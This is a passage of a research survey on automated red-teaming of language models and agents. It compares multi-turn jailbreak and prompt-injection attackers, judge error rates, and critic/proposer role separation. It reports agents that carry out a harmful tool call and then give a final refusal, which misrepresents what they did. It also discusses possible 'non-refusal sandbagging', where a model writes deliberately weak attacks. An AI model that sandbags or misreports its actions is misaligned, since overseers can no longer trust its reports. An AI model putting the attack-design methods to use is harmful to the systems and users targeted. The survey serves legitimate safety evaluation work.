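A larger budget gives an attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly counts a share f of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one false success in K failed responses is then 1 − (1 − f)^K, which is the formula for the chance of success in repeated attempts, with the judge's error rate in place of the attack's success rate.

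Suppose a judge independently mistakes 2% of safe responses for successful attacks, and a single mistake is enough for the whole attack to count as a success. An attack that used its whole budget against a target that never gave in would then have an ASR of about 18% in MT-JailBench's limited setting, with 10 responses, and 64% in the abundant one, with 50.

Real judges don't make errors this evenly. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, X-Teaming had up to 20 interactions per goal and succeeded on one goal out of 159. If the judge had wrongly passed each response with 2% probability, 20 responses per goal would have produced about 53 spurious successes. Judges seem to recognise flat refusals very reliably. They more often misjudge replies that engage with a request without fulfilling it, and multi-turn attacks produce many of these.

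MT-JailBench's results fit this explanation. On GPT-5, requiring three judges to agree removed a fifth of X-Teaming's successes at 10 interactions and a third at 50.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had classed as successful jailbreaks. They rated 1,437 of them, or about 22%, as harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample left out everything the first judge had classed as harmless, including the obvious refusals, so this result applies to difficult cases and doesn't mean judges are wrong half the time in general. But the responses classed as successful determine the attack success rate.

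In one comparison, the attack with the most attempts had the highest attack success rate (ASR) before the researchers adjusted for false positives and the lowest afterwards. That attack, Best-of-N, varies a request at random and can draw up to 10,000 responses.

Some papers on attacker teams give judge errors too little weight. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) describe a team that plans several turns ahead, keeps a library of tactics and returns to earlier points in a conversation when an attack stalls. They estimate that their judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless responses, and that this causes an error of about 2.5 points in the attack success rate. They also say that successful attacks require sustained violations over four or five turns, but they count an attack as successful after a single verdict of "severe violation" at any turn.

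If the judge wrongly counts 12% of failed responses as successes, it has a 64% chance of miscounting at least one of eight failed responses, the same as for 50 responses at a 2% error rate. The error rate for severe violations is probably lower than 12%, because that figure covers violations of any severity. Even so, ATTCK-R's average lead over X-Teaming, 70.6% to 67.2%, is too small to mean much with this judge.

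Requiring several judges to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges, each with a 2% false-positive rate, would all count the same failed attack as a success eight times in a million. MT-JailBench's three judges are one model, GPT-4o, given three sets of instructions, so they probably share many of their errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that even judges built on different models sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Requiring agreement also misses more real successes. If each judge independently catches 90% of them, all three will agree on only 73%.

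*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking one judge about the same response several times and counting the response only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes errors caused by randomness in the judge's output, but not errors the judge makes consistently.

More capable judges make consistent errors too. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against safeguards for financial services, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as a judge. They picked out 274 attacks that had been counted as successes, but whose written explanations suggested that the judge had credited a different bad behaviour from the intended one. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 and confirmed that every attack had missed its goal. Because these cases were chosen for looking suspicious, they don't give an error rate.

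Using the same judge for every attack doesn't solve the problem either, because a judge can favour one attack over another even with the same instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some attacks confuse the target into making up answers, which common judges tend to count as successes.

### The result with both controlled

These are the success rates with at most 10 interactions when all three judges had to agree:

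| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | Foot-in-the-Door | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |

The gaps between Crescendo and X-Teaming are 4 to 8 points, or 7 to 12 goals out of 159. Treating the goals as independent gives a rough standard error of about five points for each gap, so no single gap is convincing. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o was five points lower with the large budget than with the small one, which also suggests random variation of about this size. The two attacks are best treated as roughly level at this budget.

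X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 is a little more credible than the other gaps because it appears at all three budgets. But it doesn't extend to all difficult targets. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 interactions, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of goals and X-Teaming on 3.1%.

The budgets are also equal only in the number of exchanges with the target. MT-JailBench doesn't limit the work that the attacker does between exchanges. X-Teaming's planning doesn't count toward the limit, and neither do the three model steps behind each rewrite. If the limit were on tokens or money, the team would probably do worse. Rahman and colleagues report that, under the same turn limit, ATTCK-R used about 53,000 tokens per conversation, while GALA, an earlier planning attack, used 32,000.

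### Which parts of an attack matter

Zhang and colleagues next tried to find out which modules caused the differences. They started with Crescendo and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from another attack, using GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 interactions. They kept the best version each time before moving on to the next module.

Prompt generation mattered most. Replacing Crescendo's generator with any of the others lowered the ASR substantially, while the best refinement and flow control modules brought moderate gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming do well because they write each message after reading the target's latest reply. The experiment with Llama 2, where a request that built on the previous reply worked far better than one that didn't, supports this. Crescendo's generator also has examples of successful attacks to copy, but these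 alone are unlikely to explain the result because Chain of Attack's generator has examples too.

The experiment covers only one target, and the researchers had to simplify several modules to make them fit together. X-Teaming's generator, for example, could use only its first plan. The researchers also chose the generator before they tested refinement and flow control, so they would have eliminated a weaker generator that works unusually well with a particular refinement method.

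The researchers then combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX, which they tested on 21 targets with 20 interactions and no restarts. CrescendoX beat both original methods on 19 targets, while Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The average ASR was 71% for CrescendoX, 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming. Crescendo beat X-Teaming on 13 of the 21 targets.

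Only the five-point judge scored these runs, and it also guided the rewriting, so some of CrescendoX's successes may be spurious. That probably doesn't explain all of its lead over Crescendo, which averages 16 points and exceeds 25 on several targets. At 10 interactions, requiring all three judges to agree lowered the success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming by 6 to 12 points each, and the drops were similar for both on most targets.

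CrescendoX drops X-Teaming's planner and keeps its prompt optimizer, so its result is better evidence for a separate step that revises failed messages than for a separate planner. This agrees with X-Teaming's own ablation, but neither tests whether revising requires a separate session.

### Pipelines, not numbers of agents

MT-JailBench compares whole pipelines under equal conditions, which is a large improvement on comparing published figures, but it doesn't isolate the number of agents, so it can't show that one agent is as good as several. Crescendo and X-Teaming differ in their strategy, instructions, method of rewriting messages and rule for retrying, as well as in how many roles they have. Any of these differences could account for the gap between them, or several could cancel out.

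The other three attacks, none of which is designed as a team, reached only 17.6% to 44.7% on GPT-4o, well below X-Teaming. The spread among the attacks without a team is about 50 points, while the gap between the best of them and X-Teaming is 7.5 points, so how an attack writes its messages evidently matters far more than whether it divides the work.

A direct test would keep X-Teaming's instructions, model, judge and total number of tokens, but have one model plan, write and revise in a single context. Many papers on multi-role systems don't include such a test. Rahman and colleagues compared ATTCK-R with X-Teaming and two other multi-turn frameworks, but not with one plain model on the same budget. Their ablations show that ATTCK-R's tactic library raises the attack success rate, but not that maintaining it requires several agents.

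In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) test whether a target model's answers stay faithful to a source text. One model writes misleading questions, the target answers them, and three other models vote on whether each answer is faithful. The authors state that they ran no single-model baseline and that their case for using several roles is therefore a design rationale. They argue that a model shouldn't grade its own attacks, that several judges make it possible to measure disagreement, and that separate roles allow comparisons between model families.

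These are good reasons to separate the judge from the attacker, but they have little to do with attacking as a team. The attacking model gets no information about the target's response, so it can't revise its attack. The system is closer to a single attacker with one attempt and an outside jury. Alotaibi and colleagues could keep the jury and still compare one attacking model with several.

Like Chouldechova and colleagues before them, Nguyen and colleagues recommend an even simpler baseline, which is to repeat the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without disguise, 100 times each, at a standard randomness setting. Every request succeeded at least once according to a check for refusal phrases. The share of requests with at least one success was 50% under a stricter judge, which also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing,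 and about 42% in one author's informal reading. PAIR reached 8% on this model with the same strict judge and at most nine responses per request.

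## How well does one capable model attack alone?

Plain repetition is the simplest baseline for a team to beat. A harder baseline is a single capable model that plans its attack, reads the target's replies and changes its approach, all in one context. Attackers like this do well against many models. Their most striking success rate is 97%, but that figure pools 36 conversations per goal.

### One reasoning model, one set of instructions

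Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested four attackers with almost no supporting program: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received a goal and a set of instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. It had no separate planner or critic and no feedback from a judge. A large reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and the target never receives that text, so the attacker can plan and criticise its own attempts in private.

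However, the researchers did part of a planner's job by supplying a good deal of strategy. Their instructions, refined through extensive pretesting, suggested persuasive techniques, recommended a gradual approach and explained how to respond to refusals. The attackers mostly used the suggested techniques, and they didn't seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target.

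The goals were 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and weapons. Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Grok 3 was also a target, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a target and an attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the three scores, which made the maximum a strict standard because a reply probably needed a 5 from every judge to reach it. They also scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the models'.

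### What the 97% counts

The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals got the maximum score at least once in the whole experiment, even if only against the weakest target. Each goal had 36 conversations, one for every pair of attacker and target, with ten chances in each, or 360 in total.

The rates for individual attackers still pool nine targets, and the rates for individual targets pool four attackers:

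| Attacker | Success on at least one target | Target | Success by at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Single conversations succeeded less often than this. For requests about drugs, the category with the fewest successes, 2.3% of replies got the maximum score. Each conversation had ten replies, so at most 23% of the conversations about drugs can have succeeded.

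Two control experiments help explain the results. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly, no target gave a maximum-score answer to more than three of them, so the conversations clearly mattered. The researchers also gave the attackers' instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and ran it on a random subset of the goals. Only 4 of 900 replies got the maximum score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential, and the comparison is good evidence for this because DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model.

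But reasoning isn't enough to make a model a strong attacker. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model, and its average harm score was 0.55, below DeepSeek-V3's 0.89. It often told the target its plans, and sometimes it confused its role with the target's and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Separate sessions for planning and writing might have avoided some of these mistakes.

Hagendorff and colleagues write that the additional scaffolding of earlier attacks is "no longer necessary", but they didn't run any of those attacks for comparison, and they describe their contribution as conceptual rather than comparative. Their experiment shows that one model with good instructions can be a dangerous attacker, not whether a team would do better.

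### Learning from failed attempts

In these conversations, a longer attack gives the attacker both more attempts and more information. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) comes closer to separating these two advantages. In each of its benchmark's 21 scenarios, the target has a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker can write part of the material for that job. A program then checks the target's output for a forbidden result, such as a protected password.

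Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, with five runs per scenario and pairing, or 945 runs in total. A run lasts up to 15 rounds. The target starts every round with no memory of the earlier ones, while the attacker keeps its past attempts, the target's replies and the program's feedback. These are the shares of runs with a success by a given round:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All |
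|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Jain and colleagues give slightly higher final rates in the conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after one attempt would have missed nearly every weakness.

The table alone doesn't show that adaptation caused the rise, because more attempts also give an attacker more chances to succeed. At the first-round rate of 0.3%, which is based on only three successes, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 5% of the time. Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios in which both attackers had 15 attempts, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the replies. That attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and the other succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the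 target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a very large difference of 11 to 0.

I would expect some of this difference to come from variety rather than insight.

Without a history, the attacker works from the same instructions every time, so its 15 attempts may be similar. A planner could add variety without any feedback by writing 15 different plans in advance, as X-Teaming's planner does on a larger scale. The result also depends heavily on which model attacks. Opus 4.6 had 11 of the 13 successes, and GPT-5.4 had the other two.

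The control is evidence that memory helps, and it didn't require a second agent. A single attacker has more memory than any member of a team. If researchers compare a team that shares its history with a single attacker that has none, they will credit teamwork with a gain that memory could explain.

In another experiment with Opus 4.6 as the attacker, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the target also remembered the earlier rounds. The main results therefore describe an attacker that can start a new session at any time.

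*AgentLAB* (2026) also links longer attacks to higher success. The success rate of one kind of injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Those attacks spread a malicious task over several turns, so extra turns deliver more of the attack and also give the attacker more feedback.

Jain and colleagues also pooled the successes of their three attackers. Depending on the target, the pool contained 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, but it took three times as many runs. The pooled totals are exactly the sums of the individual totals because any two differently worded attacks count as distinct. With three times as many runs, the best attacker would probably have found more than the pool did.

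### The attacker's capability

A stronger attacking model can raise the success rate without any change in how the attack is organised. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They fine-tuned the attacking models to stop them refusing, then ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based attack called PAP on 50 goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal.

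Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, while targets with higher scores were harder to attack. For a typical target, the best of the four attacks follows

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). If both models score 62%, the predicted ASR is 31%. If the target scores 85% instead, it falls to 5%, and if the attacker scores 85% against a target at 62%, it rises to 80%.

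Raising the attacker's score from 62% to 67% against a target that scores 62% increases the predicted attack success rate from 31% to 40%. That nine-point increase is larger than the gap of four to eight points between Crescendo and X-Teaming under equal budgets and judges. If a paper uses a better attacking model for its team than for its baseline, the model alone can therefore produce what looks like a gain from teamwork.

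Panfilov and colleagues also swapped the judge inside PAIR while keeping the attacker fixed. Stronger judges were better at picking the most promising attempt, but the share of goals with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. TAP did much worse with a weaker evaluator, but that evaluator ended attacks early by wrongly marking attempts as successful, whereas Panfilov and colleagues scored all the replies afterwards with an independent judge. A strong judge inside the loop may matter much less if the attacker makes all its allowed attempts.

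The formula has limits. The strongest attacker tested scored only about 62% on MMLU-Pro, well below later models, and four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. The formula also covers only attackers that don't refuse. Among the unmodified models in *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 succeeded as an attacker in 16.8% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker's refusals limit what it finds, which may partly explain GPT-5.4's low rate.

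The program that runs the model also affects how well it attacks. Jain and colleagues held a competition in which every entrant used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote their own program to run it. The best attacking program's success rate was 23 points higher than the worst's.

In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the right information can make up for a weaker attacker. Their system, R³, is a team of three models. One attacks, another keeps a short record of what failed and why, and a third scores the replies. When a turn fails to raise the score, the program removes it only from the target's history, as PLAGUE does.

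With Mistral Small as the attacker, R³ succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o. The best of three other attacks reached 15.6% with the larger Mistral Large and the same budget of five runs of at most 20 queries. On a much smaller set of tasks, however, one of the other attacks beat R³ against GPT-4o by 40.0% to 26.7%. The baselines also look weak. Crescendo with Mistral Large reached only 6.7% against GPT-4o on HarmBench, compared with 67.3% in MT-JailBench under three judges and a smaller budget. The attacking models, judges and goals differ, but a gap this large makes R³'s comparison with the other attacks hard to trust.

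Based on their ablations, Novikova and colleagues attribute most of the gain to remembering which turns were rejected and why, and find that the compact record mainly saves tokens. A single attacker that keeps its failures and the judge's explanations in context should get much of the same benefit.

### Repeated sampling with no roles

An attacker can also work without planning or memory. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) varies each request at random. Its attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each target. The researchers used this curve to forecast the full results from a tenth of the samples.

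The chance of failing on any single goal shrinks exponentially with independent attempts, but the average failure rate across goals falls more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that this slower curve comes from averaging over goals of very different difficulty. Suppose half the goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.1% chance. The ASR is 33% after 10 attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Attacks on the easy goals succeed early, and later successes on the hard goals keep the average rising slowly.

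*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread in difficulty with a beta distribution to predict the ASR at a larger budget from a modest number of samples. Such forecasts need care because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that an apparent speed-up at large N may only reflect the limited size of the test sets.

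More attempts help only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct replies divided by the number of attempts, N. It also uses an exact formula to compare attacks at the same N from stored results. If k of M stored replies succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains a success is 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N), where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. With two successes in 100 replies, ten attempts have a 19% chance of including at least one success. The formula assumes independent samples, so it does not work for an attacker that learns from its earlier attempts.

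The extra successes are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a refusal may only make a harmful answer less likely, so that enough sampling eventually produces one. Alternatively, more sampling may produce more incoherent replies that happen to pass the judge. Their manual review points towards the first explanation, but they leave the question open.

### One agent with many ready-made attacks

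A single agent can also choose among attacks that other people have designed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent with more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways of transforming a request, such as translating it. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses a method, writes and runs a program to carry it out, reads the results and keeps them in its context for the next choice. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, the company behind the platform.

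The agent makes its decisions alone, but some of its tools, such as TAP, use several models. The system therefore resembles an orchestrator that can call small, ready-made teams.

In Dheekonda and colleagues' case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 goals. It ran 674 attacks with 7,727 attempts in about three hours, and the user wrote no code. They report a success rate of 85% of attacks, not of goals, but this appears to include 152 attacks that the same results classify as refusals. The results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings", of which 152 have low severity. The remaining 421 equal the total of full and partial jailbreaks. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of attacks.

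The study is also a poor test of the agent's judgement. It used only three attack methods and five transformation settings, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally compare the agent's choices with an expert's. They also didn't compare those choices with random choice or with an even rotation, which was the baseline for RedTWIZ's planner. The Dreadnode case mainly shows that one agent can save a tester a lot of work.

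### What separate roles still have to add

A reasoning model can do much of the work that earlier systems gave to a separate planner and critic. It can plan a conversation in private, respond to refusals and learn from failures that stay in its context. A separate planner is therefore harder to justify when the attacking model is strong, at least for jailbreaking chatbots. The case for omitting the planner is weaker for models like Qwen3 235B, which mixed up its roles, and for small models, whose results depend a lot on the surrounding program.

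None of these studies directly compares one strong reasoning model working in a single context with the same model working in separate sessions, given the same tokens, feedback and human-written advice. That comparison should also include several single attackers that never communicate, because a team that restarts with new plans might win only by restarting. Newer releases have since replaced the newest models in these studies, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the studies also don't measure how often a single attacker succeeds against the strongest current models.

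## Which roles should be separated when the target is an agent?

The evidence best supports using one session to work out why an attack failed and another to write the next attack. Kang and colleagues tested this with the same model in every role. Attacks succeeded most often, on 63.2% of tasks, when the target's own session explained each failure and a separate session wrote the next attempt. The rate fell to 46.2% when the target's session did both jobs. This is good evidence that separate contexts matter, but the tests didn't compare a team with a single attacker.

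### What changes when the target uses tools

A judge can score an attack on a chatbot by reading its reply, but an agent also acts, and its reply can misrepresent what it did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, describe agents that carry out a harmful tool call and then refuse the request. They often saw this with two agent frameworks (the programs that let a model use tools), the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK. They suspect the cause is that these frameworks send tool calls in batches, which leaves the model little chance to consider each one. A judge that read only the final message would record a refusal and miss the successful attack.

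DTap simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its benchmark, DTap-Bench, has 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks the state of the simulated services afterwards. The program might check whether private data reached the attacker's account or an unauthorised payment went through. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the malicious goals directly, almost all refused, so high success rates on this benchmark reflect the strength of the attacks rather than goals the agents would have accepted anyway.

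A check of this kind shows whether an attack worked, but not why it failed. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in one of the emails that an agent has to summarise, and the agent returns an ordinary summary. If the agent never opened that email, the attacker would need to put the instruction somewhere else. If it read the instruction and rejected it, the attacker would need to change the wording. If it tried to follow the instruction but got an error from a tool, the attacker would need to request a different action. The summary could be identical in all three cases.

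*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) trains an attacker by scoring how far the target moved along a known path to the malicious goal, because final results alone give sparse and unstable feedback. DTap's own attacker, DTap-Red, uses a written diagnosis instead. After a failed attempt, a separate "refinement judge" reads the attack and the target's actions and reports what went wrong, for example that the agent never saw the injection.

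### Critic and proposer

Kang and colleagues describe this loop formally. Let q be the task and xₖ the attack on attempt k. Running the target produces a trajectory τₖ, which is the record of its replies, tool calls and observations and the resulting state of the environment. The judge J turns the trajectory into a verdict yₖ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

τₖ = Exec(q, xₖ), yₖ = J(q, τₖ)

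After a failure, the critic C writes a diagnosis cₖ, and the proposer P uses it to write the next attack:

cₖ = C(τₖ), xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ)

Each role can run inside or outside the target's session. To get criticism from inside, the researchers continue the session in which the target has just resisted the attack and ask where the attack failed, which instruction or observation was responsible, and what would have to change. That session still contains the target's instructions, the tool results and any reasoning that the framework exposes. An outside critic works in a new session and sees only the record of the attempt that the program passes on.

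The target's session can then write the next attack, or the program can send the diagnosis to a separate attacker. This attacker also keeps the earlier attempts and their outcomes, but never receives the target's full context. Every new attempt starts from a fresh copy of the environment.

The tests covered four of DTap-Bench's 14 domains: telecom services, office workflows, customer relationship management (CRM) and coding. They included direct misuse by the user and indirect prompt injection by a third party. The main targets were Gemini 3.1 Pro running in Google ADK and GPT-5.1 running in both the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw, another agent framework.

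Two roles with two possible locations make four configurations. Kang and colleagues tested three, leaving out an outside critic with the target's session as proposer. These are the attack success rates:

| Critic | Proposer | All tasks | Direct misuse | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Outside | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

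The first row is the DTap-Red design. The second and third rows have the same critic, so the difference between them comes from the proposer.

### Diagnosis needs the evidence

Moving the critic into the target's session raised the success rate by 7.4 points for prompt injection and 2.9 points for direct misuse. The gain was probably larger for prompt injection because it can fail at more places that the final answer doesn't reveal. The rate rose for all three combinations of model and framework under both kinds of attack, with the largest rise for Gemini under prompt injection, from 26.8% to 43.0%.

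To find out what the critic was using, the researchers removed the target's reasoning from its context and kept the rest of the history. The separate attacker then succeeded less often in every case:

| Target | Attack | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Direct misuse | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Prompt injection | 31% | 17% |
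| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct misuse | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Prompt injection | 82% | 67% |

This experiment probably used different tasks from the main one. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 in the same framework, with its reasoning available, had rates of 85.5% for direct misuse and 66.1% for prompt injection. The rates without reasoning therefore can't be compared with those for an outside critic.

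The ablation suggests that the advantage comes from information, not from any special ability of a model to explain itself. Xu and colleagues' argument about teams built on one model applies here, since two sessions of the same model with the same text in context should behave alike. An outside critic given the complete record, including the reasoning, might do as well as the target's session. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't specify how much of the record their outside critic received. Their results support giving the critic more evidence but don't establish that the critic has to be the target.

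### Attacks are better written elsewhere

Moving the proposer into the target's session lowered the success rate by 22.3 points for direct misuse and 14.0 points for prompt injection. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict in that session's context. The session has been serving a user under safety instructions, but now also contains the malicious goal, the safeguards that stopped the attack and a diagnosis of how to get past them.

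Refusals are the most visible result. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% with an outside proposer to 47.8% with the target's session as proposer. The share of individual steps with a refusal rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. But the pattern differed greatly between frameworks:

| Target | Refusals, outside proposer | Refusals, target as proposer | Loss of success, direct misuse | Loss of success, prompt injection |
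|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | About 0% | 84.0% | 29.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 71–80% | 71–80% | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Not given separately | 3.6% | 24.9 points | 22.0 points |

Refusals could explain the first two rows. A separate proposer helped a great deal in OpenClaw, where it removed almost all the refusals, but very little with Gemini, which refused often in every configuration. Refusals don't explain the third row, because GPT-5.1 rarely refused in the OpenAI Agents SDK yet lost about as much as it did in OpenClaw. Evidently, the same model can become a worse attacker even when it doesn't openly refuse.

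### Are the weak proposals sandbagging?

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Kang and colleagues use the term "non-refusal sandbagging" for proposals that look valid but weaken or leave out the strategy in the target's own diagnosis. They call the results consistent with sandbagging and don't claim to have found a motive.

That caution is justified, because the gap may have more ordinary explanations. The target's session contains a long record of tool calls and unrelated work, which may make any writing worse. The outside attacker also has a history of earlier attempts, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the target's session gets the same history when it writes the attack. If it doesn't, part of the gap is due to memory. In the control by Jain and colleagues, memory made the difference between 13 successes and none. The outside attacker's instructions may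 also be better suited to attacking.

A control with a harmless goal would help separate these explanations. If the target's session was also bad at revising an ordinary customer email after diagnosing its problems, reluctance to attack couldn't be the whole explanation.

An attacker without the target's context can also produce weak attacks. Rahman and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 70B as a separate attacker against three targets, and it produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of the goals. Some failures were open refusals, and others were correctly formatted outputs that contained no real attack. Among the models they tried, only the Qwen3 family consistently complied. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4, which refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. *ADVERSA* instead used a Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned as an attacker, which still sometimes refused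 or drifted from its goal.

Refusals are a reason to divide the roles only if the separate session refuses less. Testers can also reduce refusals by choosing a different attacking model. One experiment in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. With an attacker like that, testers don't need to separate the proposer to avoid refusals.

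### How reliable are the numbers?

The direction of Kang and colleagues' results is more convincing than their exact size. The paper doesn't report the number of tasks in each comparison, the number of attempts allowed per task or whether the researchers repeated the runs. The success rates for direct misuse in the workflow domain, which showed the largest changes, were 44.4%, 66.7% and 22.2% in the three configurations. These rates equal 4/9, 6/9 and 2/9, so this part of the test may have had as few as nine tasks. In that case, the better critic would have led to success on two more tasks.

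The totals don't fit the breakdown by framework either. For prompt injection, no weighting of the three frameworks gives both 49.4% with an outside critic and 56.8% with the target as critic, unless the OpenAI Agents SDK had almost no tasks. The configurations may not have covered exactly the same tasks. The detailed table for the workflow domain also repeats every number in the telecom table, which must be a mistake.

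Some kinds of attack succeeded less often when the target acted as the critic. For prompt injections that tried to get improper refunds from GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, the success rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%.

DTap-Bench may be biased against the main finding, because Chen and colleagues built it from DTap-Red attacks that had already succeeded against a stand-in target, such as GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK. This selection should favour the configuration based on DTap-Red, but that configuration still came second.

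Kang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of tasks:

| Framework and attack | Both roles outside | Only the critic in the target's session | Both roles in the target's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, direct misuse | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, prompt injection | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, direct misuse | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
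| OpenClaw, prompt injection | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

Only the winner stayed the same, although they write that the same ordering persists. In three of the four rows, the target's session in both roles did better than two outside sessions, which reverses their order in the main results. Using the target as critic still gave an advantage of 5.0 to 11.3 points. Having it write the attacks as well lost 2.4 to 10.6 points, less than in the main results. The finding about critics therefore seems to generalise better than the finding about proposers.

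### Does this support attacker teams?

It supports one particular kind of team, in which the critic has privileged access to the target. A single attacker is usually separate from the target, and its context doesn't contain a user's task or the target's safety instructions, so the configuration with the target in both roles isn't a typical single attacker. The rate of 46.2% shows that a target is bad at attacking itself, but not how well one independent session would do if it both diagnosed each failure and wrote the next attack.

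Other researchers have built attackers that combine the critic and proposer roles, with good results. In PIMiner, a prompt-injection attacker introduced in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), one session diagnoses the failure and writes the next attempt. PIMiner is still a team, because other sessions choose strategies from a library and update it. During testing, the attacker receives only the target's final output and the verdict. On 21 test scenarios with up to ten attempts each, it succeeded on 61.9% against GPT-5.1, 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 4.5.

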